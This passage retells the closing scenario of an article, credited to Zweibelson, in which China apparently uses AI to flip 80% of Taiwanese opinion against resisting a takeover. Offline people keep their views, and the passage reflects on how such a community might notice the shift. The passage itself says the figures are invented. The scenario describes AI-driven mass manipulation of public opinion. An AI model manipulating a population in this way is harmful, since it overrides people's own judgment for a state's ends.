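In the article's closing scenario, China threatens to seize Taiwan with the help of its own AI. Almost overnight, and for no clear reason, 80% of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. Most of the other 20% seem to be people who don't use certain social media devices or have little access to computers, because they are old, disabled or poor. Being offline protects their opinions, but they are outnumbered four to one and can't protect their country.

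Zweibelson made up these figures, and in real life people without computers would still hear the new opinions from their relatives. But a community that got its news face to face might notice that everyone else had changed their minds at once. To warn them, it would need outsiders who still trusted it, and after thirty years of keeping to itself it might not know any.
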